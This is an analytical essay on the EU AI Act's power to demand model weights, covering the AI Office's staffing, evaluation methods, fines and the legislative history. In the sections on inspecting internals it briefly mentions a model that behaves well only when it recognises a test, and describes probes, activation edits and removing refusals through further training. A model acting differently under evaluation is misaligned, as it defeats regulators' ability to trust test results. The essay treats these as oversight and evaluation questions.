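# Regulators' Powers to Demand AI Model Weights: Political Signal, Deterrent or Bargaining Leverage

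## What a regulator can demand under the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that develop these models. Since 2 August 2026 it has had an access power, meaning it can legally compel a developer to open a model to it. Officials can use this power to send the model test questions or, at its strongest, to access the model's weights.

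An application programming interface (API) lets software send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive text back, much as a person does when using a chatbot. A regulator with API access can put thousands of test questions to a model and study the answers, but it doesn't get a copy of the model and can't observe the computation that produces the answers.

What happens in between depends on source code and model weights, which developers usually guard. Source code is the programs that engineers write to train or run a model, and a competent programmer can read it. Model weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training; together with the code to run them, they make up the model itself. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, each roughly one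 such number. Nobody can read these numbers as an auditor reads accounts, because no entry records what the model will do when someone asks for help with a cyberattack. To find out, an analyst has to run the model or use research methods that relate patterns in the numbers to behaviour, and with the largest models this takes a lot of computing hardware.

A regulator can therefore have a model's weights without understanding them. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the weights, so a regulator needs no legal power to obtain them and lacks only the means to study them. With a closed model, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to, a regulator needs both the legal power to obtain the weights and the means to study them.

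The AI Office now has the power to demand model weights, but it may not have the means to analyse them. The Next Web counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. A regulator has a capacity gap when it may legally demand more than its staff, computers and methods let it analyse. Even then, a legal power can change how people behave without anyone using it. Whether this power can do so depends on what exactly the Commission may demand, on what grounds, and what the penalty is for refusing.

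### When the powers took effect

Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act a year before anyone could enforce them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, a copy of the Act's amended timetable, the chapters on general-purpose models and penalties applied from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which contains the fines for developers of these models. Article 101 and the Commission's powers to demand information, access and corrective measures applied only from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

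The AI Office held the access power for eight days before the rules detailing what access can include took effect. The Commission adopted those rules on 20 July 2026 in an implementing regulation, a secondary law that fills in the working details of a parent act. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The gap had no reported practical effect; the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

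Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. If so, the access power could extend to the internal models that developers guard most closely.

### Article 91: information

The Office's ordinary tool is the request for information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether the developer complies.

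The amount of documentation depends on the model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document certain information about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

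A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer stays responsible for what they send. The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the Office, can also prompt a request if it shows why the information is needed. Before sending a request, the Office may hold talks with the developer, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

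Under Article 91, the Commission mostly receives the developer's own account of what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it built. The Commission could perhaps argue that weights count as "additional information", but a developer would surely point out that the Act covers access to the model in a separate article, with its own conditions.

### Article 92: evaluation and access

*Article 92* in the European Commission's consolidated text lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The first is to assess whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel.

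The two grounds differ in ways that matter for weights. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but it must first try asking for information. It can evaluate only the most advanced models for systemic risk, but the article does not require it to ask for documents beforehand. Nor does the article require an alert from the panel, since the words "in particular" make such a warning the typical trigger but not the only one. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as a sequence designed to escalate from information to evaluation to corrective measures. The Commission will probably follow this sequence, but the text allows it to start evaluating a systemic-risk model without requesting information first.

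Once an evaluation is open, the Commission may request access to the model under Article 92. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it. Article 91 requires a purpose but not reasons. The added requirement would matter to an Office with a capacity gap, because it would have to explain in writing why it wanted weights that it might not be able to study.

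The article is less clear about what the Commission may ask for. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording does not mention weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense because they are produced by training rather than written by engineers. The Act's text alone therefore leaves room for doubt about whether the power covers weights.

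The implementing regulation removes the doubt about what the Commission thinks. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include:

- access through APIs;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define further;
- access to source code;
- access to model weights;
- access to the infrastructure on which the developer hosts the model;
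- access to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is interacting with the model.

Under the same paragraph, access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to ..." (the developer). The draft had already named source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, as MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported.

The reference to employees may be the most far-reaching item. A developer's own researchers can often use versions of a model that the public never sees, such as versions without the filters that block dangerous requests. Officials with the same access could test what the model can do, including what the public product blocks. They could do much of this by sending the model questions and reading its answers, which would be far less work for a small team than analysing the weights.

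Article 2 also limits a developer's ability to comply on paper while frustrating the evaluation in practice. The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the work. The Commission may set minimum requirements for the model's response speed and volume, so that the connection is not too slow for useful testing. It may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is meant to prevent the developer from reading the test questions and training its model to pass them.

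The Commission has limits too. It must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The regulation's preamble bases these requirements on legal certainty and proportionality, the EU law principle that a public measure must suit its aim and go no further than necessary. An implementing regulation can add detail to its parent act but cannot widen it, so the Commission's claim to weights depends on whether they fall within the phrase "appropriate technical means and tools" in Article 92.

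The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, either through a call for expressions of interest or directly from the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Before appointing an expert, it must also assess their information security. A developer can object in writing to an expert who it thinks does not meet these requirements. The Commission can therefore hire expertise it lacks, but only if it can find qualified people who have not recently worked for the companies under evaluation.

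### Access is not custody

The regulation does not require that access to model weights include handing over a copy. One possible arrangement is custody, where the regulator holds its own copy. Another is on-site access, where the regulator or its experts examine the weights on the developer's systems and leave with findings but no copy. A decision under Article 2 could require on-site access and still count as a demand for weights.

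The wording suggests that officials may inspect a model on the developer's systems but not take a copy. The regulation refers to access to weights, access to the hosting infrastructure and access like that of employees, who work on their employer's systems. The EU has also shown that it can grant an explicit power to copy. The Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026 that amends the AI Act, gives the AI Office separate powers over AI systems, the products built on models, where the same company develops both model and system. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, officials inspecting such a company may enter its premises in the Union, take copies of data and records in any form, and seal rooms for the duration of the inspection. Article 92 contains no such powers, so officials cannot use it to enter a developer's premises and take a model that the developer refuses to open.

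Still, the regulation does not rule out the Commission holding a copy of the weights. The developer must give the Commission access to every element of the model needed for the evaluation, and the Commission sets the technical means of access. If it could show that a particular test would work only on its own computers, it could argue for a copy. It would then have to keep that copy secure, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. An agency with few staff would have to do this in addition to evaluating the model.

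### Article 93: corrective measures

Access matters to a developer only because of the measures that may follow. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a developer take steps to comply with its basic obligations or to mitigate a systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

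Only the demand for mitigation expressly requires an evaluation, which must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Office would struggle to meet that condition if it could not evaluate the model, but it is not obliged to use the weights, and tests through an API might raise enough concern. The article does not require an evaluation for withdrawal or recall, the harshest measures on the list. In emergencies, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one that holds on first examination) that the developer has infringed the Act.

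A developer of a systemic-risk model may also be able to settle. The Office may open a structured dialogue before it requests measures, and the developer may use the talks to offer commitments. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies under investigation offer remedies and avoid a formal finding against them. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or if the decision to close them relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

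### Article 101: what a refusal costs

Sources disagree on the fine for refusing access. Christoph gives the general maximum as 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but puts the maximum for ignoring a request for information or denying access at 1% or €7.5 million. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, so the lower cap would reduce Alphabet's maximum fine by about €6 billion.

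The text of the Act does not support the lower figure. *Article 101* in the European Commission's consolidated text sets a single cap of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap applies to four kinds of conduct, whether intentional or negligent: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to comply with a request for information or answering it falsely, failing to comply with a corrective measure, and failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also gives only the 3% cap.

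The 1% figure appears in Article 99. That article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, sets a maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. It does not cover refusing access to a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus has since extended the 1% tier to false answers given to the AI Office about the AI systems it supervises, but for those systems too, defying an order for access falls under the 3% tier. The Omnibus did not change Article 101, so the date of Christoph's article, May 2026, does not explain the discrepancy, which looks like a confusion of Articles 99 and 101.

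Three per cent is the maximum fine, and a developer would have several chances to get a lower one. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the developer has made. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

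Article 101 still has a weakness in that it mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company holds out, but sets no rate for them. The Omnibus does set one for AI systems, at up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day. A company that refuses to open a model therefore faces a large fine under Article 101, but no clearly defined penalty for each further day of refusal.

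### Four answers

These provisions are consistent with at least four explanations of what the power does for an office that cannot analyse weights. It may be a political signal from legislators to developers and voters that no part of a model is beyond public authority. It may be a reserve power, which the EU wrote down early so that the Office would have it once it had the skills to use it. It may be a deterrent, because developers have a reason to report truthfully if they think someone could one day check their reports against the model. Or it may be leverage, if developers would offer other concessions to avoid opening their weights.

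## What agencies can do with model weights today

All four explanations assume that the AI Office cannot analyse a model's weights. That is mostly right, but a regulator can learn a good deal about a model without its weights, and the Office already pays outside researchers to build tests for this purpose.

To analyse a large model's weights on its own premises, an agency would need storage secure enough to resist foreign intelligence services, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. It would also need many linked AI chips. Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and a high-end chip has about 0.2 terabytes of memory, so the agency would need around 15 chips just to load the model and many more to run thousands of long tests in a reasonable time. It would need engineers to keep the model running, and people who know enough about virology or hacking to judge whether its answers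 are dangerous. To learn more than the answers show, it would also need interpretability research, which relates patterns in the weights to behaviour, but even developers' own researchers can so far explain only part of what they find.

### The AI Office's staff

The 36 people The Next Web counted in July 2026 are almost certainly the staff of the AI Safety unit, one of six units in the Office, although the article did not name it. The figure fits Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which put the combined staff of that unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a slightly higher count from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit. Most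 of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, which is useful for testing whether a model can hack and for guarding weights, but less useful for interpreting them.

The Office has grown quickly from a low base. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff in December 2024, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the Act. Voss has argued that the compliance and safety units alone need at least 200. Christoph cites a lower target from the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

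The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that about 40 more posts will open during 2027, mainly in the two units and subject to the budget. Not all of them are for people who could test a model, since they include posts for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The contracts run for one year at first, with extensions up to six. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported 38 additional people as if they were about to start work, but that number probably refers to the same posts, for which applications stayed open until 8 September. If the Commission fills all 40 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people.

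The Office's hiring record gives some reason to doubt that it will. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. It appears to have fallen well short, since Virkkunen put the total at just over 140 months later. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over $1 million. The Commission hires only EU citizens, and hiring takes months. At least two of the Office's staff left for its British counterpart in 2025.

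Senior posts took longer still. The Office was created in June 2024, but its AI Safety unit had no head until the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, reported in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the European Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until enforcement began in 2026. Abate works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, so the Office now has a senior scientist whose field is close to the problem.

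### Its budget for testing

Transformer, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, put the Office's funding at €46.5 million. Much of the technical work goes to contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a tender worth €9.08 million to help the Office assess the risks of general-purpose models. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gave the breakdown:

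| Subject of the contract | Value |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing models that act as agents, for example by operating a web browser | €1.08 million |

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the group will spend three years modelling how such harm could occur, building evaluation tools and attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. The funding averages €600,000 a year for all six organisations together, which is less than some AI companies pay a single researcher.

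Judging by these descriptions, the tender pays for studying models' behavior rather than their internals, and it does not include computers on which the Office could store a developer's weights. In its job call, the European Commission asks for specialists in AI chips and the infrastructure that runs models, but does not mention a computing cluster for them to use. The EU co-owns several supercomputers, but researchers and companies share them, which makes them an awkward place to store weights that a developer wants to keep secret.

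### The British and American agencies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is much better equipped. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, at least twice the AI Safety unit's total staff. It also has priority access to large computing resources. The institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and recruit from nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

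When Transformer compared the two bodies in 2025, the institute had no equivalent of the AI Act and depended on developers to give it access to closed models voluntarily. Even so, it had tested more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. An agency with skilled staff and a budget can evidently do a lot without the right to demand weights, but it can test a closed model only on terms the developer accepts.

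The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has likewise tested closed models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It has also evaluated open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Like the AI Office, the centre pays outside experts for some of this work, sometimes the same ones. SecureBio, a member of FAR.AI's group, had won a contract for biological evaluations from the US centre before it began work for the EU (SecureBio, 2026). The Office may benefit from that experience, but the overlap also fits Christoph's warning that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

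### Testing through an API

Most evaluation works this way. An evaluator might ask the model for help making a virus more transmissible, or tell it to break into a practice network and record how far it gets. None of this requires the weights. The AI Office can do it with its present staff and contractors if the developer gives them access to the model. Before August 2026, the Office could not count on this. The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, although Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

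Testing a model can be expensive even when an agency has access to it. A model that fails at a hacking task after a few attempts may succeed if the evaluator pays for a longer run. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the UK institute's warning that low-budget tests may understate cyber risks for this reason, and that the most informative tests may be expensive. An agency short of money could therefore have all the access it needs and still underestimate the model's risks.

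### Testing with safeguards removed

A chatbot may refuse requests because of a separate filter or because the model was trained to refuse. To learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed both, an evaluator needs a version without the filter or the refusal training. The developer can provide this version through an API.

An agency with the weights could remove the model's refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies. This would take modest effort for a small open-weight model, but for one the size of Kimi K3 it would require far more hardware than running the model does, and engineers who had done it before. A unit of about 40 people would do better to ask the developer for the unrestricted version, which the implementing regulation's wording on employee-level access appears to cover. But the agency would have to trust that the version it receives is as capable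 as the one the developer uses.

### Inspecting the model's internals

To study a model's internal workings, researchers need either its weights or a way to observe it while it runs on the developer's computers. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which users never see. A researcher can record the activations while the model processes true and false statements, then train a small program, called a probe, to distinguish the two. If the probe also works on new statements, the model probably has an internal representation of truth, and the researcher can look for cases where its answers contradict that representation. The researcher can also alter the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

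A regulator could use the weights to find out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. API tests are poor at detecting this because the model may recognise them too.

The AI Safety unit could probably run a few such studies with outside help, and it could practise on open-weight models. Neither it nor a bigger agency could certify a large model as safe this way, because a probe detects only what its designer thought to look for. The unit would not need to hold the weights if the developer let the unit's researchers record and alter activations on site.

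### Confirming that the model is the one on sale

A developer could in principle show the regulator one model and sell another. Holding the weights only partly guards against this. The regulator can compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes, and use it later to check whether a second file is identical. But customers' questions go to the developer's servers, and to know which file those servers are running, the regulator needs access to the hosting infrastructure or chips that can produce a cryptographic proof of the software and weights they are running.

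A rougher check needs only API access, and the Office could do it now. The regulator repeatedly sends the same questions to the model it examined and to the public product, then compares the answers statistically. This would probably expose a much weaker or more cautious substitute, but it could miss a small change. Many differences would also have innocent causes, because developers update their products often, compress models to save money and send easy questions to smaller models. The Office can't do the stronger check yet, though it has advertised for staff with experience in model-weight security and in confidential computing, the field that produces such hardware proofs.

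### Whether the gap is closing

The capacity gap is therefore large for work on a model's internals but small for tests through an API, including those with safeguards removed, where the main constraints are the developer's cooperation and the cost of running enough tests. The Office is narrowing the gap. The staff working on the Act have roughly doubled since Voss's count, and the Commission is now explicitly recruiting for interpretability. In October, though, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the technical know-how for enforcement was still being built.

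According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter also covered an open letter from Pour Demain and others urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as how much computing they used and how their models scored in evaluations. Officials could check the computing against training records and the scores by rerunning the tests, neither of which involves interpreting weights.

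More staff would not solve every problem. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access alone leaves the Office dependent on developers' judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Developers do not have to disclose these as decisions, and Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible. Officials would not find these decisions in the weights, even with full access. They are more likely to be in internal policies and test plans, which the Office can request under Article 91.

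## Why legislate a power the agency cannot yet use

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, when the AI Office was still taking shape. When the Commission spelled out its claim to model weights in July 2026, the Office still had few people who could study them. Legislators may have mainly wanted to show that they had authority over the most powerful models, and cared less about whether anyone could exercise it. Or they may have expected the Office to become able to use the power later. In either case the power would probably have gone unused at first, so early disuse doesn't show which motive they had.

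### A law as a signal

The idea that a law can work mainly as a symbol owes most to the American political scientist Murray Edelman. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that most people follow politics from a distance and want to know that someone is dealing with their concerns. A sternly worded statute reassures them, and they stop pressing. The industries it covers, which are few and well organised, keep dealing with the regulator for years after the public loses interest, and they often keep most of what they had before. Edelman, who drew his examples from American regulation, including antitrust law, also noticed that the provisions with the least effect on who gets what tend to receive the most publicity.

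The Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert and colleagues later studied how this happened with a 1948 law that limited housemaids' working hours. They interviewed maids and their employers, and found that many knew little about the law and that it had hardly changed how the maids worked. Enforcement depended largely on a maid complaining about the family she lived with. Aubert concluded that the law had settled a political dispute by giving reformers a statute and opponents weak enforcement.

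In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), the legal scholar John Dwyer described a different route to the same result. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 told the Environmental Protection Agency to limit hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety", apparently regardless of cost. The agency found this too drastic and avoided applying it by listing very few pollutants. By 1990 it had regulated seven. Dwyer's case is the closer parallel to model weights, because officials may also hesitate to demand weights when doing so would be expensive and provoke a fight.

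Jens Newig, a German political scientist, proposed in 2007 that a law is symbolic when it does little to achieve its stated purpose but greatly benefits the politicians who pass it. By this definition, a weak law is symbolic only if someone also gains from appearing to act.

In 2023 the EU's politicians did have something to gain. In *The European AI Act is here!*, Breton (2023), the commissioner then responsible, called the deal on the Act "Historic!" and said the EU was the first continent with clear rules for AI. A few days earlier, the Council's presidency had told national ambassadors that the AI Office would be the first body in the world able to enforce rules on general-purpose models, and an "international reference point". It would have been hard to present the office this way without giving it the right to look inside a model. Including that right required almost no immediate spending,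 since staff and computers would be paid for later, if at all.

Even a symbolic power may be useful. Some Dutch legal scholars, including Bart van Klink, use "symbolic legislation" in a more positive sense, for laws that state a principle and leave people to work out what it requires. In this sense, Article 92 would establish that trade secrecy does not put any part of a model beyond public authority, even if no official examines a model's weights for years.

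A harsher criticism is that a power the agency cannot yet use gives the public false assurance. Suppose a developer reports that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the report turns out to be wrong. Voters who had heard that the EU could inspect any model would reasonably have assumed that someone had inspected this one. If they had known that nobody could, they might have pressed for another safeguard, such as compulsory outside testing before release. The false assurance would also help the developer, which could point out that a regulator with sweeping powers had raised no objection.

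But a power can only give people false comfort if they have heard of it, and few seem to have heard of this one. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note dated 26 January, summarises the final deal for ambassadors under 14 headings. It covers the duties of model developers, the new Office and the fines, but does not mention access to models or source code. Under Edelman's theory, a power meant for show should get more attention than that. If the power was a signal, it was probably meant for developers, whose lawyers read the whole text.

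### Budget, procedure and use

A purely symbolic power would probably have no budget, no procedure and no use. The access power partly fits the first of these. The EU is paying for tests of models' behaviour and hiring people who know about securing weights, but its tenders and job adverts mention no computers on which the Office could run a developer's model. The Office wouldn't need them if it meant to use the developer's computers, which weakens this evidence.

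The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out a detailed procedure for using the power, including how to dismiss unsuitable experts. It lists source code among the material that a developer may submit in its defence, and it lets only named outside lawyers and technical experts see unredacted documents in the case file. Article 92 required the Commission to adopt rules on how evaluations work, so the existence of a procedure proves little by itself. But the Commission chose to name weights without being required to, and it knew how many staff it had when it did so.

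The Office's reported steps since August have been requests for information and questions to developers. A compliance evaluation has to begin with such requests, so even if the Office fully intends to use the power, one would expect no known demand for weights in the first four months.

The Commission's record with other digital laws is a better guide. The Center for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) asks whether these laws change what companies do or "remain symbolic gestures". By then, the Commission had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest technology companies. It had also taken 19 enforcement actions in about half a year under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. After Romania annulled a presidential election over manipulation on TikTok, the Commission opened an investigation,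 and TikTok added 120 specialists in manipulation and improved its labelling of political content.

CFG also describes a study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which used AI models to classify Facebook posts from Polish and Lithuanian accounts in 2023 and 2024. The study found no overall fall in harmful content after the Digital Services Act took effect. CFG interprets this to mean that the law works while the public is paying attention and loses its effect when it isn't, which is close to what Edelman would have predicted. The Commission therefore seems more likely to use the access power once, after a scandal, and then let it lapse than to leave it unused for ever.

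### How "source code" entered Article 92

The words "including source code" were a late addition to the access power. Someone may have added them for effect, as a signal, but the drafts don't show who did.

| Date | Text | What officials could demand | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Datasets, including by remote access; source code where necessary | High-risk AI systems |
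| June 2023 | Parliament's amendments | Trained models and their parameters, as a last resort | High-risk AI systems |
| 28 November 2023 | Council presidency's draft | Access through APIs or other remote means | General-purpose models |
| 26 January 2024 | Text agreed with Parliament | Access through APIs or further means, "including through source code" | General-purpose models |
| June 2024 | Final Act | Access through APIs or further means, "including source code" | General-purpose models |

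The first two rows concern systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let national authorities see these systems' source code. The Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which EUR-Lex prints beside the proposal, replaced source code with the trained model and its "relevant model parameters", which in practice means weights. Officials would have had to try every other reasonable way of checking the system first, and to delete what they had received when the investigation ended. KEI's *New EU AI legislation* quotes a matching amendment that would have given the same access to the notified bodies that certify products. The Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its members evidently understood that source code reveals little about a trained model and that examining one requires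 the parameters.

General-purpose models got their own enforcement chapter only in the last weeks of negotiation. The first draft in the table with a power to access them is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency's note of 28 November. It allowed access through an API or other technical means "enabling remote access", a phrase that seems to come from the 2021 provision on datasets, but did not mention source code.

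The negotiators reached their deal between 6 and 8 December, and the new wording appears in the text of 26 January. The change most likely dates from the December talks, because the Council of the European Union says the January work was to align the preamble with articles already agreed. The Council's note gives no reason for the change and does not identify who proposed it.

The Parliament may have added the reference to source code, since it had already asked for deep access to models. But it had deleted the words "source code" elsewhere, and the Commission had introduced them in 2021. The Commission was also drafting text at the time. Its *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, lists changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal". The member states as a group seem less likely, because France and Germany were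 among those still arguing in early 2024 for lighter rules on the most powerful systems, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. My guess is that the wording came from the Commission and met a demand from the Parliament, but the documents do not settle this.

The 6 December draft also exempts some open models from certain duties if their developers publish the parameters, "including the weights". The drafters therefore knew the word but didn't use it in the access power. Someone who had thought hard about how to examine a model would probably have asked for weights before source code. The access power's wording thus looks like borrowed boilerplate, which fits the symbolic reading fairly well.

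Other changes from the same weeks are hard to explain as political signals. The January text dropped "enabling remote access", which had ruled out work on a developer's premises, and "ex-post", which had confined evaluations to some point after the event. It also made withdrawing a model from the market a separate measure, whereas the November draft had listed withdrawal among the steps that needed an evaluation first. Voters would not have noticed these edits, but negotiators would have had reason to make them if they thought somebody would eventually use the chapter.

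### A power held in reserve

The first argument for a reserve power is that legislation is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the powers over general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, more than five years later. An agency that asked for the power only once it had the skills to use it could expect to wait years, while developers released many new models. Compared with that delay, enacting the power early has little downside.

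The drafters also seem to have known that the skills were missing. In the draft preamble of November 2023, the Council of the European Union gave the future Office the mission of developing "Union expertise and capabilities" in AI. It proposed using existing resources, including the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU co-owns supercomputers, and the EU's testing facilities for AI. The final deal gave developers a year in which the Commission could not fine them, which also gave the Office a year to recruit. These measures do not concern weights specifically, but they show legislators granting powers in the expectation that capacity would follow.

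The claim that legislative chances are rare now looks weaker. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, about two years after its adoption and less than a year after the Commission proposed the changes. If legislators can amend the Act that quickly, they could have waited to include the power until the agency was able to use it.

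Reopening a law is risky, though, because opponents of a power also get another chance to weaken or remove it. During the negotiations on the Omnibus, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the member states' draft might reduce the AI Office's freedom of action. In the end the Office gained powers to inspect companies that build AI systems on their own models. The access clause kept its original wording, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces. A supporter of strong access would probably still rather defend an existing power than ask for a new one in a year when the political mood favours deregulation.

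The Commission named weights in its own implementing regulation 12 days after the Omnibus, without needing the legislature to mention them. The broad wording of Article 92 suits a reserve power because the Commission can fill in the details as the technology changes.

The weakness of the reserve argument is that it would justify almost any power, and it includes no date by which the Office must be able to use it. If the Office still cannot examine weights in 2030, its defenders can keep saying that the power is held in reserve, though by then it would be hard to tell from a symbol. The argument is only convincing if someone can show how the Office would get from its present staff to a working evaluation.

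### Hiring the expertise

Hiring outside experts under Article 92(2) is the most direct way to do that. The experts must meet the Act's criteria for members of the scientific panel, which include expertise in AI and independence from developers. With on-site access, a hired team would use the developer's computers, so the Office would not need its own chips or secure storage for a copy of the weights.

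Articles 3 and 4 of the implementing regulation give the Commission other ways to engage experts besides an open call or a direct appointment from the panel. It can place applicants to a call on a standing list and pick from it later without a new procedure, which would save months in an urgent case. It can also buy the work through ordinary public procurement. Experts can apparently be organisations as well as individuals, since the Commission must consider their ownership and governance when judging their independence.

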